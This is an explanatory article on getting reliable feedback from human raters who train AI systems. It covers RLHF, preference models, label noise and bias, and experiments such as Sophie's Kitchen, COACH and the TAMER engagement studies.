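# Designing interfaces and procedures that get reliable feedback from people who train AI systems

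## How human feedback trains AI systems, and what "reliable" means

Developers train many AI systems partly on human judgments. A person watches a simulated robot or reads two chatbot answers, then presses a button, picks the better output, gives a score or clicks a thumbs-up. A learning algorithm uses thousands of these responses to change the system's behaviour. The best-known procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to build ChatGPT. People's judgments depend on what they see, how the question is worded, how much time they have and how much they are paid. Designing those conditions draws as much on human–computer interaction and survey research as on machine learning.

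A rater is any person whose judgment of an AI system's behaviour helps to train or evaluate it. The word "trainer" is narrower and means someone who teaches an agent (a program that acts in some environment) while it acts.

### From a judgment to a trained system

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Nobody can write a comparable scoring rule for how well a table has been cleaned or how helpful an answer is. A person cannot give every reward either, because the agent may need thousands of hours of practice.

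Christiano, Leike and colleagues avoided this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) by training a second neural network, called a reward model, to predict how highly people would rate a piece of behaviour. The model learns from a modest number of human judgments, and its predictions serve as the reward.

Their system ran three processes at the same time. In the first, the agent practised in an Atari game or a robot simulation and adjusted itself to earn more predicted reward. In the second, software cut pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from recordings of that practice and sent them to a rater, who chose the better clip, declared a tie or answered "can't tell". The third refitted the reward model to all the comparisons so far. Collecting comparisons throughout training matters because the agent's behaviour changes in ways that the early comparisons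 don't cover. When the team collected every comparison at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

Raters took three to five seconds per comparison on average, so an experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The simulated robots learned from 700 human comparisons each and the Atari agents from 5,500. As a baseline, the team trained agents on labels from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score. On the robot tasks, human labels were between half as efficient and equally efficient, except on one task where they did better, apparently because the instructions told raters to favour a robot that stood upright. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour with no ready-made reward, from 900 comparisons in under an hour.

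These results show that the procedure works with people. They are weaker evidence of how good ordinary raters are, because the researchers themselves gave the feedback for the backflip and for two of the robot tasks. Each human result also comes from a single run, while the results for the alternatives are averages of three or five runs.

The version for language models has the same basic structure. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps: train a language model to follow requests, collect human preferences between its answers and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. After a model has learned from bulk text, developers now combine RLHF with training on example answers and on tasks whose results a computer can check. Human preferences remain the main source of feedback on qualities that no program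 can verify, such as tone.

### Kinds of feedback

A pairwise comparison, which asks a person which of two outputs is better, is one of many feedback formats. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 141 papers and sorted feedback along nine dimensions, such as whether the person evaluates, instructs or describes. Most practical systems use one or more of six kinds of feedback.

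| Kind | What the person does | What the algorithm receives |
|---|---|---|
| Live reward | Presses a "good" or "bad" button while the agent acts | A value tied to a moment, with some doubt about which action earned it |
| Comparison | Picks the better of two outputs | An order without a distance |
| Rating | Scores one output on a scale, or with a thumb up or down | A value on that person's own scale |
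| Ranking | Orders several outputs from best to worst | One comparison for every pair in the list |
| Correction | Edits the output or redirects the robot | A better version beside the original |
| Written comment | Explains what is good or bad | Text that still needs translating into a reward |

The formats that give more information also take more effort. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs, and the labelling screens for OpenAI's InstructGPT made use of this. A correction gives more information than a click, but the person must be able to produce something better. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found it much easier for people to be consistent when comparing than when scoring. That finding came from their experience with raters. Their numerical test of the two formats used exact scores from the simulator and involved no people. In that test, comparisons worked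 much better on the robot tasks, but neither format was consistently better on Atari.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

To get from choices to rewards, an algorithm needs a preference model: a formula that connects a person's goals with the choices that person makes. The usual one dates from 1952 and carries the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each output a reward r and sets

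P(A preferred) = 1/(1+exp(-(rA-rB)))

The predicted chance that a rater prefers one response over another depends only on the gap between their rewards. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess similarly convert a difference in points into a chance of winning. Fitting a reward model uses the same formula to estimate rewards from raters' choices. If raters choose A over B in 73 cases out of 100, the best-fitting gap is 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences, and the single number r represents whatever the raters were responding to, which may not be what the developer had in mind.

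The Bradley-Terry formula is a special case of Boltzmann rationality, a more general model of a fallible rater. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use this model to describe nearly every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, where the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × reward). At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best option. With two options and β = 1, the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula. The options are the two clips in a comparison, or everything the person could have done in a demonstration. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that when nobody displays the options, the designer has to guess them and may guess wrong.

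A Boltzmann-rational rater chooses almost at random when two options have nearly equal reward, and rarely errs when the gap in reward is large. Halving β has the same effect as halving every gap. In an example from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), it lowers a rater's accuracy on a pair from 90% to 75%. Choices alone therefore cannot distinguish a careless rater facing a large gap from a careful one facing a small gap, because the formula uses only the product of β and the gap. Estimating β separately can help. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that a Boltzmann model with a fitted β approximates many known systematic biases well enough to improve the inferred reward.

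### Noise and bias

Real raters also make errors that don't depend on how close the options are, such as hitting the wrong key or ceasing to read. Suppose the true gap is 1 and 20% of labels flip at random. By the formula in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), the share of labels favouring A is then 0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 27%, or about 64%. An algorithm that ignores the flips will estimate the gap at about 0.57.

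These errors shrink the measured gaps unevenly but don't change their order. A true gap of 3 shrinks to about 1.2, because the measured preference can no longer exceed 80%, however lopsided the pair. An algorithm that knows the error rate can undo the shrinkage. Christiano and colleagues built in such a correction by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random.

Experiments confirm that reward learning tolerates many random label errors. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), random noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and the trend found with clean labels persisted, though the results fit it slightly less closely. The researchers suspect that it takes more labels for the errors to average out when the labels are noisy. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that reward models scored 0.804 on a standard test with a quarter of the labels corrupted at random,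 0.757 with half and 0.722 with three quarters. With entirely random labels, the score fell to 0.532, about what guessing would give.

More data cannot remove systematic bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through a case in which some condition raises the preference for one type of answer by 15 percentage points in a fifth of all judgments, which moves the average by three points. Raters then split 53 to 47 between two equally good answers, and the reward model scores the favoured one 0.12 higher. With 10,000 labels on such pairs, the sampling error is about half a point, so the shift looks like a firm human preference.

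Training on the reward can then enlarge it. RLHF normally includes a penalty of strength λ that keeps the new model close to the old one. At the theoretical optimum, training multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(0.12/λ), which is more than 3 for an illustrative λ of 0.1.

The condition Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe is psychological strain among raters who work with distressing material, and they have no direct evidence that it distorts preference labels. The algebra holds for any bias that raters share, such as a preference for longer answers. Some systematic errors do little harm, though. *Beyond Binary Preferences* also tested a consistent shift in how labels used the scale, and the reward models hardly changed, plausibly because such a shift leaves most answers in the same order. The dangerous biases favor a feature of the output that the trained system can then produce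 more of.

### Agreement, consistency and validity

In everyday speech, "reliable" covers several properties that researchers measure separately. Inter-rater agreement is how often different people give the same judgment on the same item. Test-retest consistency is how often one person gives the same judgment when shown an item again. Low agreement between people may reflect honest differences of taste, but if one person reverses a judgment within an hour, the change is probably noise. Validity is whether a judgment measures what it is meant to measure.

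Raw agreement can flatter, because two people who guess will sometimes coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters label answers "acceptable" or "harmful" and agree on 80% of them. If each uses the two labels equally often, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.6. If each instead says "acceptable" 90% of the time, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.82)/0.18, or about −0.11, slightly worse than guessing. In this second case, out of 100 answers, the raters both accept 80, disagree on 20, and never flag the same answer as harmful, so their 80% agreement doesn't help a developer find harmful answers.

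Reports of kappa should therefore include the split of labels. *LLM-REVal* (2025), a study of AI peer reviewers, reports a kappa of about 0.52 between its human annotators, which it calls moderate. That kappa would correspond to 76% raw agreement if the labels were split evenly and 91% if they were split 90/10.

Neither agreement nor consistency guarantees validity. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues describe a case in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* in which raters watched a robot on flat video and could not judge depth, so the learned reward missed the intended behaviour. Raters watching the same flat video can all make the same mistake and repeat it the next day, so agreement and consistency can both score high when the ratings are wrong. Finding such an error requires an outside standard, such as the robot's actual position in the simulator.

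But choosing the standard is not always simple. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics study with five volunteers, most raters who saw certain pairs of clips preferred the one with the lower official score because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy. Whether they were wrong depends on whether the developer wanted high scores or graceful movement.

### The interface and the protocol

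Decisions about the interface and the protocol shape a rater's judgment. The interface is what the rater sees and can do, including the display, the buttons, the scale and the wording of the question. The protocol is the set of rules for recruitment, instructions, pay, time, checks and the order of items.

In the 2017 experiments, contractors compared two clips and used four arrow keys to answer left, right, tie or can't tell. Their instructions were to pick the clip in which "better things happen". They signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet, and those who judged Atari games had to play the game themselves for five minutes first. Both the interface and the procedure affected the results. Showing single frames instead of clips would have required significantly more comparisons to reach the same performance, and one contractor's departure from the usual schedule caused irregular progress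 on a robot task.

Even so, experiments on such choices are scarce. Lambert calls interface design more of an art than a science, and Shi (2026) complains in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* that alignment research often treats it as an implementation detail.

One reason is that much of the research uses no people. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) explain in *B-Pref* that human input is slow and nobody can look up a person's true goals, whereas a simulated rater follows a known reward and allows exact measurement. Their simulated raters have a Boltzmann β and can be made imperfect in chosen ways. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, another puts more weight on the end of a clip, and others skip poor pairs or declare ties. Algorithms that did well with perfect labels often did badly once the raters could give wrong ones.

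Studies disagree on how closely such programs match people. A method in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averaged 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones over seven tasks, although on one task it fell from 108.1 to 90.8. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) also found only a small gap, with eight participants. By contrast, *Preference Transformer* (2023) found that scripted and human labels often disagreed, and that two rival algorithms performed much worse with human labels. The labelers were the researchers themselves, who were experts in the task, so inattention or ignorance is unlikely to explain these results. The script added up rewards and did not account for context that a person saw at once, such as which way the agent was heading.

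Simulated raters are even more limited for studying interfaces. They compute their answers from the reward, so enlarging the clips or rewording the question changes nothing unless a programmer writes in an effect, in which case the experiment only reproduces the programmer's assumption. Simulation is better suited to studying other parts of a protocol, such as how many comparisons to collect and which pairs to choose. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that it is poorly suited to studying fatigue, distraction and misunderstood instructions. They add that simulation studies usually compare methods by the number of labels each one needs, which is unfair when one question takes a person far longer to answer than another.

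## Sophie's Kitchen: what people mean when they press a reward button

In 2006, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal of the MIT Media Lab studied how untrained people use a reward button. Earlier projects had let people supply the reward for robots and game characters, and most treated it like any other reward from the environment. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* tested that assumption with Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game in which the player teaches a simulated robot to bake a cake.

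### The game

The robot Sophie stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. Flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray start on the shelf. Sophie can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object. To bake the cake, she must put flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them, pour the batter into the tray and put the tray in the oven. A sample solution in Thomaz's doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006), takes 28 actions. The kitchen has about 10,000 possible states, with two to seven actions available in each. A disaster, such as putting the eggs in the oven, brings a reward of −1 and sends Sophie back to the start.

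The player gives reward by dragging the mouse up to make a green box or down to make a red one. The size of the box sets a value between −1 and 1, and releasing the button sends it. Sophie keeps moving while the player decides. Players can also click on an object to show that the reward is about it. The learning algorithm ignores this detail, which the researchers recorded only to find out what players meant.

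Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that stores a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. When an action earns reward r and leads to a new state s′, the program updates the value:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.3 × [r + 0.75 × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term with "max" is the value of the best action in the new state, reduced by a quarter because that action lies in the future. If all values start at zero and the player sends +1, the value of the last action rises to 0.3. Sophie chooses among the actions with the highest values.

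Eighteen people came to the laboratory and played for as long as they thought necessary. They rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, with a wide spread. The instructions told them they could send feedback but could not tell Sophie what to do. The researchers then tested whether Sophie could bake the cake alone and paid each player $5 to $10 according to the result. The software logged every action, state change, reward, disaster and success, and the players gave interviews afterwards. A software error cut four sessions short, so some analyses cover only 13 people.

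### What the players did

Many players used reward to point at what Sophie should do next. The clearest evidence is that 15 of the 18 players rewarded the bowl or tray at least once while it sat empty on the shelf. No useful action leaves it that way, so such a reward makes sense only as a request to pick it up. Eight players gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object Sophie had just used, and many said in interviews that they were pointing to the next one.

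Q-learning can't represent such a request. If Sophie has just turned to the shelf and the player rewards the bowl to ask her to pick it up, the update raises the value of turning to the shelf and does nothing for picking up the bowl. The study doesn't show how often people used ordinary rewards this way, because it tested only rewards attached to an object. Being able to click on objects may itself have encouraged people to point to them.

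Players also praised more than they criticised, and on average 69.8% of a player's rewards were positive. Sophie's improvement cannot explain this, because most players already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when she was still acting largely at random. Some told interviewers they thought she would learn better from positive feedback. Another possible reason is that criticism seemed to have no effect. Thomaz and Breazeal, in a shorter paper also called *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, point out that a reward in Q-learning changes the agent's choices only when the agent returns to the same state, which can take a long time.

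Generous praise causes trouble for an algorithm that maximises total reward. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), give the example of an owner who gives a dog a biscuit for every step along the path towards the house. The dog will learn to go home if it wants to know which steps are right, but if it wants biscuits it will walk back and forth along the path forever. With Sophie's discount, a reward of 1 on every second step, starting now, is worth about 2.3 in total, while a single reward of 1 for finishing is worth 1. The owner can remove the cycle by punishing backward steps enough to cancel the biscuits, or by rewarding only arrival. In the paper's three sets of experiments, people strongly tended to use reward to signal which actions were right, even when this created such cycles.

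Players changed their strategy as they formed an idea of how Sophie learned. They gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected people to tire of giving feedback. In interviews, players said they gave more feedback once they saw it was helping. Many also tried the object rewards early on, noticed that they had no special effect, and stopped using them.

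An ordinary reward signal gives the same average reward for the same action in the same state. When a player's habits change halfway through, the program may record a change in the value of Sophie's actions even though only the player has changed. The timing was also unhelpful, since Q-learning benefits more from early rewards than from late ones.

All but one of the 18 players taught Sophie the task despite the mismatch between human reward and the algorithm. But a player's strategy greatly affected how long training took, according to MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* project page.

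### Guidance, gaze and undo

Thomaz then changed the game in three ways and tested each change with new players.

The first change separated guidance from reward. A right-click now drew a yellow square around an object to mean "pay attention to this", and the left button still sent reward. Sophie waited 1.5 seconds before each action. If guidance arrived, she picked at random among the actions that involved the marked object. Otherwise she chose as before.

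The "undo" change made Sophie respond visibly to criticism. If a player sent a reward below −0.25, she immediately reversed her last action where possible, for example by putting down an object she had just picked up. The criticism also lowered the action's value in the usual way. Thomaz tested undo online with 97 players. The online game offered at most five actions at a time, so the two experiments have different baselines.

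| Average per player | Without guidance | With guidance | Without undo | With undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions needed to learn the task | 816 | 368 | 256 | 224 |
| Failed attempts | 18.9 | 11.8 | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| Failures before first success | 18.7 | 11.0 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Different states visited | 124 | 63 | 48 | 42 |

Guidance more than halved the number of actions in the test with ordinary players. Some gain was almost certain, because naming the right object removes most of the wrong choices. When Thomaz herself trained Sophie on a simplified task, guidance cut the number of actions by 39%. The players' results show that people without expert knowledge could also choose useful objects at useful moments. The pause before each action may have helped by giving them more time to think.

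Undo reduced failures by 37%, but the 12% reduction in total actions was not statistically significant. Thomaz used one-tailed tests throughout, which make significance easier to reach because they check for a difference only in the expected direction. The large effects on failures would still be significant under a stricter test. The comparison measured Sophie's learning, not whether players became more willing to criticise once she responded.

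The remaining change added gaze, so that before acting, Sophie looked for one second at the object of each action she was considering. Many glances showed that she had many equally good options, and a quick decision showed that she had settled on one. Players in both groups of this experiment could give guidance. Those who played without gaze gave 36% of their guidance when Sophie had three or more options, compared with 48% for those who played with it. The share given when she had three or fewer options was 85% without gaze and 79% with it.

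These categories overlap, because moments with exactly three options count in both. Subtracting the overlap shows that guidance at moments with more than three options rose from 15% to 21%, while guidance at moments with fewer than three fell from 64% to 52%. Players shifted their help modestly towards the moments when Sophie was uncertain, and the glances may not account for all of it. Sophie also paused longer when she had more options, which gave players more time to help, while the pause in the other group was always the same length. The experiment measured when people gave guidance, so a separate test would be needed to show faster learning.

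Thomaz also tried visible cues on Leonardo, a physical robot with an expressive face. Eighteen people, nine in each of two groups, taught it the names of three buttons and then had it switch them all on. In the first group, the robot's gaze and gestures showed what it had understood, and the task took 105 seconds on average. In the second, the robot moved only as the task required, and the average was 176 seconds. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. The robot's gaze already showed the first group whether it had attached a name to the right button, so they asked it to point to a button 1.4 times on average, compared with 6.9 times in the second group.

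### COACH: feedback relative to current behaviour

The redesigned game still used Q-learning, which treats a person's reward as a fixed property of an action. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) changed that assumption. They first tested whether people judge an action relative to what the learner usually does. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After every step, they gave feedback on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

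The dog's behaviour followed a script. In the first two rounds it walked through the green squares, took a safe detour, or took the best route, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the detour. On average, people rewarded the first step of the detour only when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour. Those who had seen the dog walk through the green squares gave the step an average of +9.8, while those who had already seen the detour gave it −18.3 and those who had seen the best route gave it −10.8.

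MacGlashan and colleagues describe such feedback with the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total discounted reward if the learner takes action a now and then behaves as it currently does. V(s) is the expected total if it follows its current behaviour from the start. The advantage is therefore how much better or worse the action is than what the learner would do on average.

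Suppose the dog chooses once between the best route (worth 10), the detour (worth 6) and the green squares (worth 0). Early in training it crosses the green squares 80% of the time and takes each of the other routes 10% of the time. Its current behaviour is worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.6 on average, so the best route has an advantage of 10 − 1.6 = 8.4.

| Current behaviour | Value of that behaviour | Advantage of best route | Advantage of detour |
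|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly crosses green (80%) | 1.6 | +8.4 | +4.4 |
| Mostly takes the detour (80%) | 5.8 | +4.2 | +0.2 |
| Always takes the best route | 10 | 0 | −4 |

A trainer who follows this rule praises the best route warmly at first and says nothing once the dog always takes it. The trainer also praises the detour early on but criticizes it later. Under Q-learning, the trainer's silence would make the dog unlearn the best route. If the next state has no value, an action's value falls from 1 to 0.7 after one unrewarded step and to 0.49 after two.

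COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, uses the feedback differently. Many reinforcement learning programs have an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which calculates whether each step went better or worse than expected. In COACH the person replaces the critic. After each action, the program changes the numbers θ that control the agent's behaviour:

change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

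Here f is the person's feedback, π(s, a) is the probability of the action, ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that makes the action more likely, and the constant α sets the size of the step. Praise makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence leaves θ unchanged. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the agent's behaviour improves until no small change to θ can improve it.

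With COACH, a TurtleBot (a small wheeled robot with a camera) learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in under two minutes. The program linked each button press to what the robot had been doing 0.2 seconds earlier, to allow for human reaction time, and spread the credit over the moments before that. TAMER, an older method that learns to predict the trainer's feedback, learned three of the five and tended to forget earlier lessons. One of the researchers did all the training, using the strategies that COACH was built to exploit, so the test is weak evidence of how COACH would work with ordinary users.

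The dog experiment also fits the advantage function less well than the main result suggests. If a dog has always taken the detour, taking it again has an advantage of zero, yet people gave the dog −18.3. They apparently compared its choice with the best route as well as with its past behavior. This is consistent with Ho and colleagues' finding that people use reward to mark actions as right or wrong.

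This matters because COACH depends on what the feedback means. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, showed that the original version can settle on poor behaviour if people report only whether each action was correct, or only its immediate reward. COACH doesn't discount later rewards, so it can favour a distant reward when the task calls for a quick one. They added the discount and proved that the new version, E-COACH, converges under all three kinds of feedback, provided the person uses one kind consistently. Their experiment used a simulated grid, and people may well mix the three kinds.

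### Changing the interface or the algorithm

The guidance square and COACH solve different problems. COACH can cope with a trainer who praises less as the agent improves, but it would still credit a reward aimed at the empty bowl to whatever Sophie had just done. The guidance square lets the trainer direct Sophie to the bowl instead, but Q-learning would still weaken what she had learned when the praise stopped.

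An extra control lets people state what they mean, so the program doesn't have to infer it from a number. But it also takes effort from the player and suits some tasks better than others, because guidance needs objects to point at and undo needs actions that the agent can reverse. A new algorithm requires no extra effort from the person, but it works only as well as its assumption about what people mean. Developers can also teach people to give the kind of feedback an algorithm is designed to use.

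The interface changes have stronger evidence from untrained people, because dozens of players tested guidance and undo, while a single expert trained the COACH robot. Developers could combine the two approaches. COACH trainers give feedback relative to the agent's current behaviour, which MacGlashan and colleagues note people can only estimate by watching. Sophie's glances showed the actions she was considering before she took one, which is the information a COACH trainer needs.

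## Scores, rivals and games: keeping trainers engaged

Sophie's players gave feedback at a rising rate for most of their training, but trainers in later experiments usually gave plenty early on and very little afterwards. Between 2012 and 2020, W. Bradley Knox, Guangliang Li and their colleagues tried to keep trainers involved by changing how the agent behaved or what the screen showed. Trainers often gave more feedback as a result, but more feedback did not reliably produce better agents.

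### TAMER: predicting the trainer's reward

These experiments all used TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Peter Stone developed at the University of Texas at Austin. A TAMER agent learns to predict how much reward its trainer will give each possible action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. In the simplest version, the prediction is a weighted sum:

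Ĥ(s, a) = w · φ(s, a)

Here φ(s, a) is a list of features describing action a in state s, and w is the list of weights. In Tetris, where the player fits falling pieces into complete rows, the agent chooses where each piece lands. It uses 46 features, such as changes in the height of each column and in the number of holes. When the trainer sends feedback h, the program corrects the weights, with a constant α setting the size of the step:

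w ← w + α × [h − Ĥ(s, a)] × φ(s, a)

Suppose the program predicts a reward of 0.5 for a placement that leaves a hole, and the trainer presses the negative key twice, which sends −2. The error is −2.5, so the program adjusts its weights to lower its predictions for this placement and others like it.

TAMER uses only the reward for the immediate action, on the grounds that a person who judges a move has already thought about where it leads. In Ho and colleagues' example, a dog paces back and forth to get biscuits. A TAMER dog would avoid this because, at each point on the path, it would take the step with the highest predicted praise, which is the step towards the house.

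With a practised trainer, the method can be fast. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020), one of the researchers trained an agent to score 120 points in a Mario game within 12 attempts. A conventional reinforcement learning program needed about 500 attempts.

### Why feedback falls, and an agent that misbehaves

Trainers may fall silent because they get tired or bored, as paid data labellers do, or because they have less to say. The people who trained MacGlashan and colleagues' virtual dog stopped praising the detour once it no longer improved on the dog's earlier behaviour. If trainers are silent because they are satisfied, the silence does little harm, and pushing them to keep pressing keys will produce feedback they don't mean. In Li's experiments the agent stopped learning until the next key press, so it did not lose earlier lessons during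 silence, but it also kept any mistakes nobody had commented on.

In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues first tested whether people give less feedback because they know they are teaching. Their main hypothesis was that teachers would give less feedback once the agent seemed good enough, while people reviewing a recording would continue as before. In a Tetris experiment with 57 students, 27 knew they were training an agent and 30 believed they were critiquing a recording. The two groups gave feedback about equally often and produced equally good agents. A Bayesian comparison favoured "no difference" by more than four to one on both measures.

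In their other experiment, with 79 students, the agent deliberately chose worse moves when a trainer gave feedback less often, in order to provoke more. The software tracked the recent rate of feedback and gave each move one fifth of the weight of the move after it. After an unbroken run of feedback, one move without feedback therefore cut the tracked rate from 100% to 20%, and a second in a row cut it to 4%. As the rate fell, the agent became more likely to choose a mediocre move or even the worst one available. For comparison, some trainers had an agent that always chose the move with the highest predicted reward. Others had an agent whose bad moves followed another trainer's rate of feedback, so it chose bad moves just as often, but not in response to their own feedback.

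In the full sample of this experiment, the amount of feedback did not differ significantly between agents, though later papers often cite it as evidence that a misbehaving agent gets more feedback. The agents that always played their best learned significantly more than either kind of misbehaving agent (p = 0.015 and 0.024). The researchers tested every agent with its deliberate errors switched off, so the misbehaving agents' lower scores reflect poorer learning.

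The claim about feedback comes from a smaller analysis of 36 trainers whose agents had learned to play reasonably well. Analysing them separately made some sense, because deliberate errors hardly stand out when an agent already plays badly. Trainers whose own silences triggered the misbehaviour responded more often than those with well-behaved agents, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1), and one group had just ten people.

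Knox and colleagues suggest two reasons why the misbehaving agents learned less. Feedback on bad moves teaches an agent to tell mediocre moves from terrible ones, but the agent needs to choose among the best few. The misbehaviour may also have frustrated people into giving poorer feedback. Relabelling all the moves with one fixed scoring rule would show how much the choice of moves mattered, but the researchers left that test for future work.

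### Showing performance or uncertainty

In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues added a bar graph above the Tetris board without changing how the agent played. They recruited 70 people over the internet and through posters, and invited them to train an agent as often as they liked for seven days. The analysis covers the 51 who trained one agent as instructed. Of these, 16 saw a graph of how many lines the agent had cleared in each game, 19 saw a graph of how uncertain the agent was about each move, and 16 saw no graph.

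The program calculated uncertainty from the distance between the current board and the three most similar boards on which the trainer had already given feedback:

U = 0.55 × d1 + 0.30 × d2 + 0.15 × d3

If those distances are 10, 12 and 20, the uncertainty is 12.1. When the trainer presses a key, the current board joins the list at a distance of zero. The three smallest distances are then 0, 10 and 12, and the uncertainty drops to 4.8. The drop is the same whether the trainer praises or criticises, and whether or not the judgment is right.

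| Compared with no graph | Performance graph | Uncertainty graph |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent training | 220% more | 128% more |
| Moves during training | 565% more | 274% more |
| Presses of a feedback key | 165% more | 390% more |
| Lines cleared per game by the final agent (926.5 with no graph) | 1,241.8 | 645.1 |

Both graphs increased the amount of feedback, but the researchers, like Thomaz, used one-tailed tests. In a two-tailed test, the increase in key presses with the performance graph would narrowly miss significance. Neither difference in the number of lines the agents cleared came close to significance (p = 0.27 and 0.24), so chance could explain the apparent benefit of one graph and the apparent harm of the other.

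*Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015), the fuller account, interprets the pattern with a management maxim, "you get what you measure". Trainers who saw the score worked to improve it, while those who saw the uncertainty worked to reduce it. The records of where trainers gave feedback offer some support. Trainers with the uncertainty graph responded to a much wider range of board shapes, and within that group, those who responded more selectively had better agents.

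A simulation supports the same reading. The researchers took the records of people who had seen no graph and added random praise or criticism to a quarter of the moves those people had left unrated. Agents retrained on these records ended up about as uncertain and about as bad at Tetris as agents trained by people who had seen the uncertainty graph. After the first 400 moves, adding feedback to half of the unrated moves matched the uncertainty better, as if people had pressed keys more freely once the agent stopped improving. The simulation shows that meaningless feedback could produce these results, but not that people actually gave it.

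Sophie's glances also showed uncertainty, but they pointed to particular objects, and the player had to choose one. The Tetris graph showed only a level of uncertainty, which a trainer could lower by pressing any key without looking at the board.

### Competing with friends

Li, Hung and colleagues (2014), in *Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents*, added competition to the performance graph. Using a Facebook app, 85 people trained Tetris agents under one of four conditions: no display, the performance graph, the graph with a leaderboard of friends and other users, or the graph and leaderboard with notifications of their agent's rank while they were away from the app.

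Trainers with a leaderboard trained longer and gave feedback on more moves than those without one. Adding notifications raised the average training time but lowered the median, which suggests that a few enthusiasts trained far more while the typical person trained less. Agents from the leaderboard groups also cleared more lines on average, but the short report gives no significance test for that difference.

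Trainers who moved the mouse over the leaderboard more often also had better agents, with correlations of about 0.7. This is weak evidence that the leaderboard improved the agents, because trainers who spend longer training have more chances to look at it, and those whose agents are winning have more reason to.

The published accounts disagree about whether the notifications helped agents learn. *Learning from Human Reward Benefits from Socio-competitive Feedback* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2014) reports that they led to more training but no better agents. It suggests that some trainers were teaching a more complex way of playing that suited a different scoring rule. *Social interaction for efficient agent learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2017) concludes from the same 85 people that notifications did improve learning. It also reports higher performance under a scoring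 rule that trainers might have had in mind. That rule may well be a fairer test of what people were trying to teach, but the result is weaker evidence because the researchers turned to the rule after seeing the first results.

### Mario at the museum

The largest TAMER experiment took place at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained agents to play Infinite Mario, a version of *Super Mario Bros*. Families and groups of friends, up to four people at a time, sat in the same room facing away from each other and trained their own agents for up to 15 minutes. Everyone saw a performance graph, so the experiment didn't test whether the graph helps. Some groups also saw a leaderboard with the first names, latest scores and ranks of the people in the room.

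The researchers also told some participants that happy and sad faces would train the agent along with the key presses, when in fact the agent learned only from the keys. After exclusions, 498 people remained in the analysis.

The number of moves with feedback rose briefly in every group and then fell steeply, with or without a leaderboard. Li, Hung and Whiteson's first analysis, in *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* (2015), found that the leaderboard very slightly increased feedback from people who used only the keys (p = 0.05, correlation 0.10). Among people who had also heard the instruction about faces, the difference was even smaller and not significant. Li and colleagues later analysed feedback over time and found only a non-significant trend towards more feedback in the first 1,000 moves.

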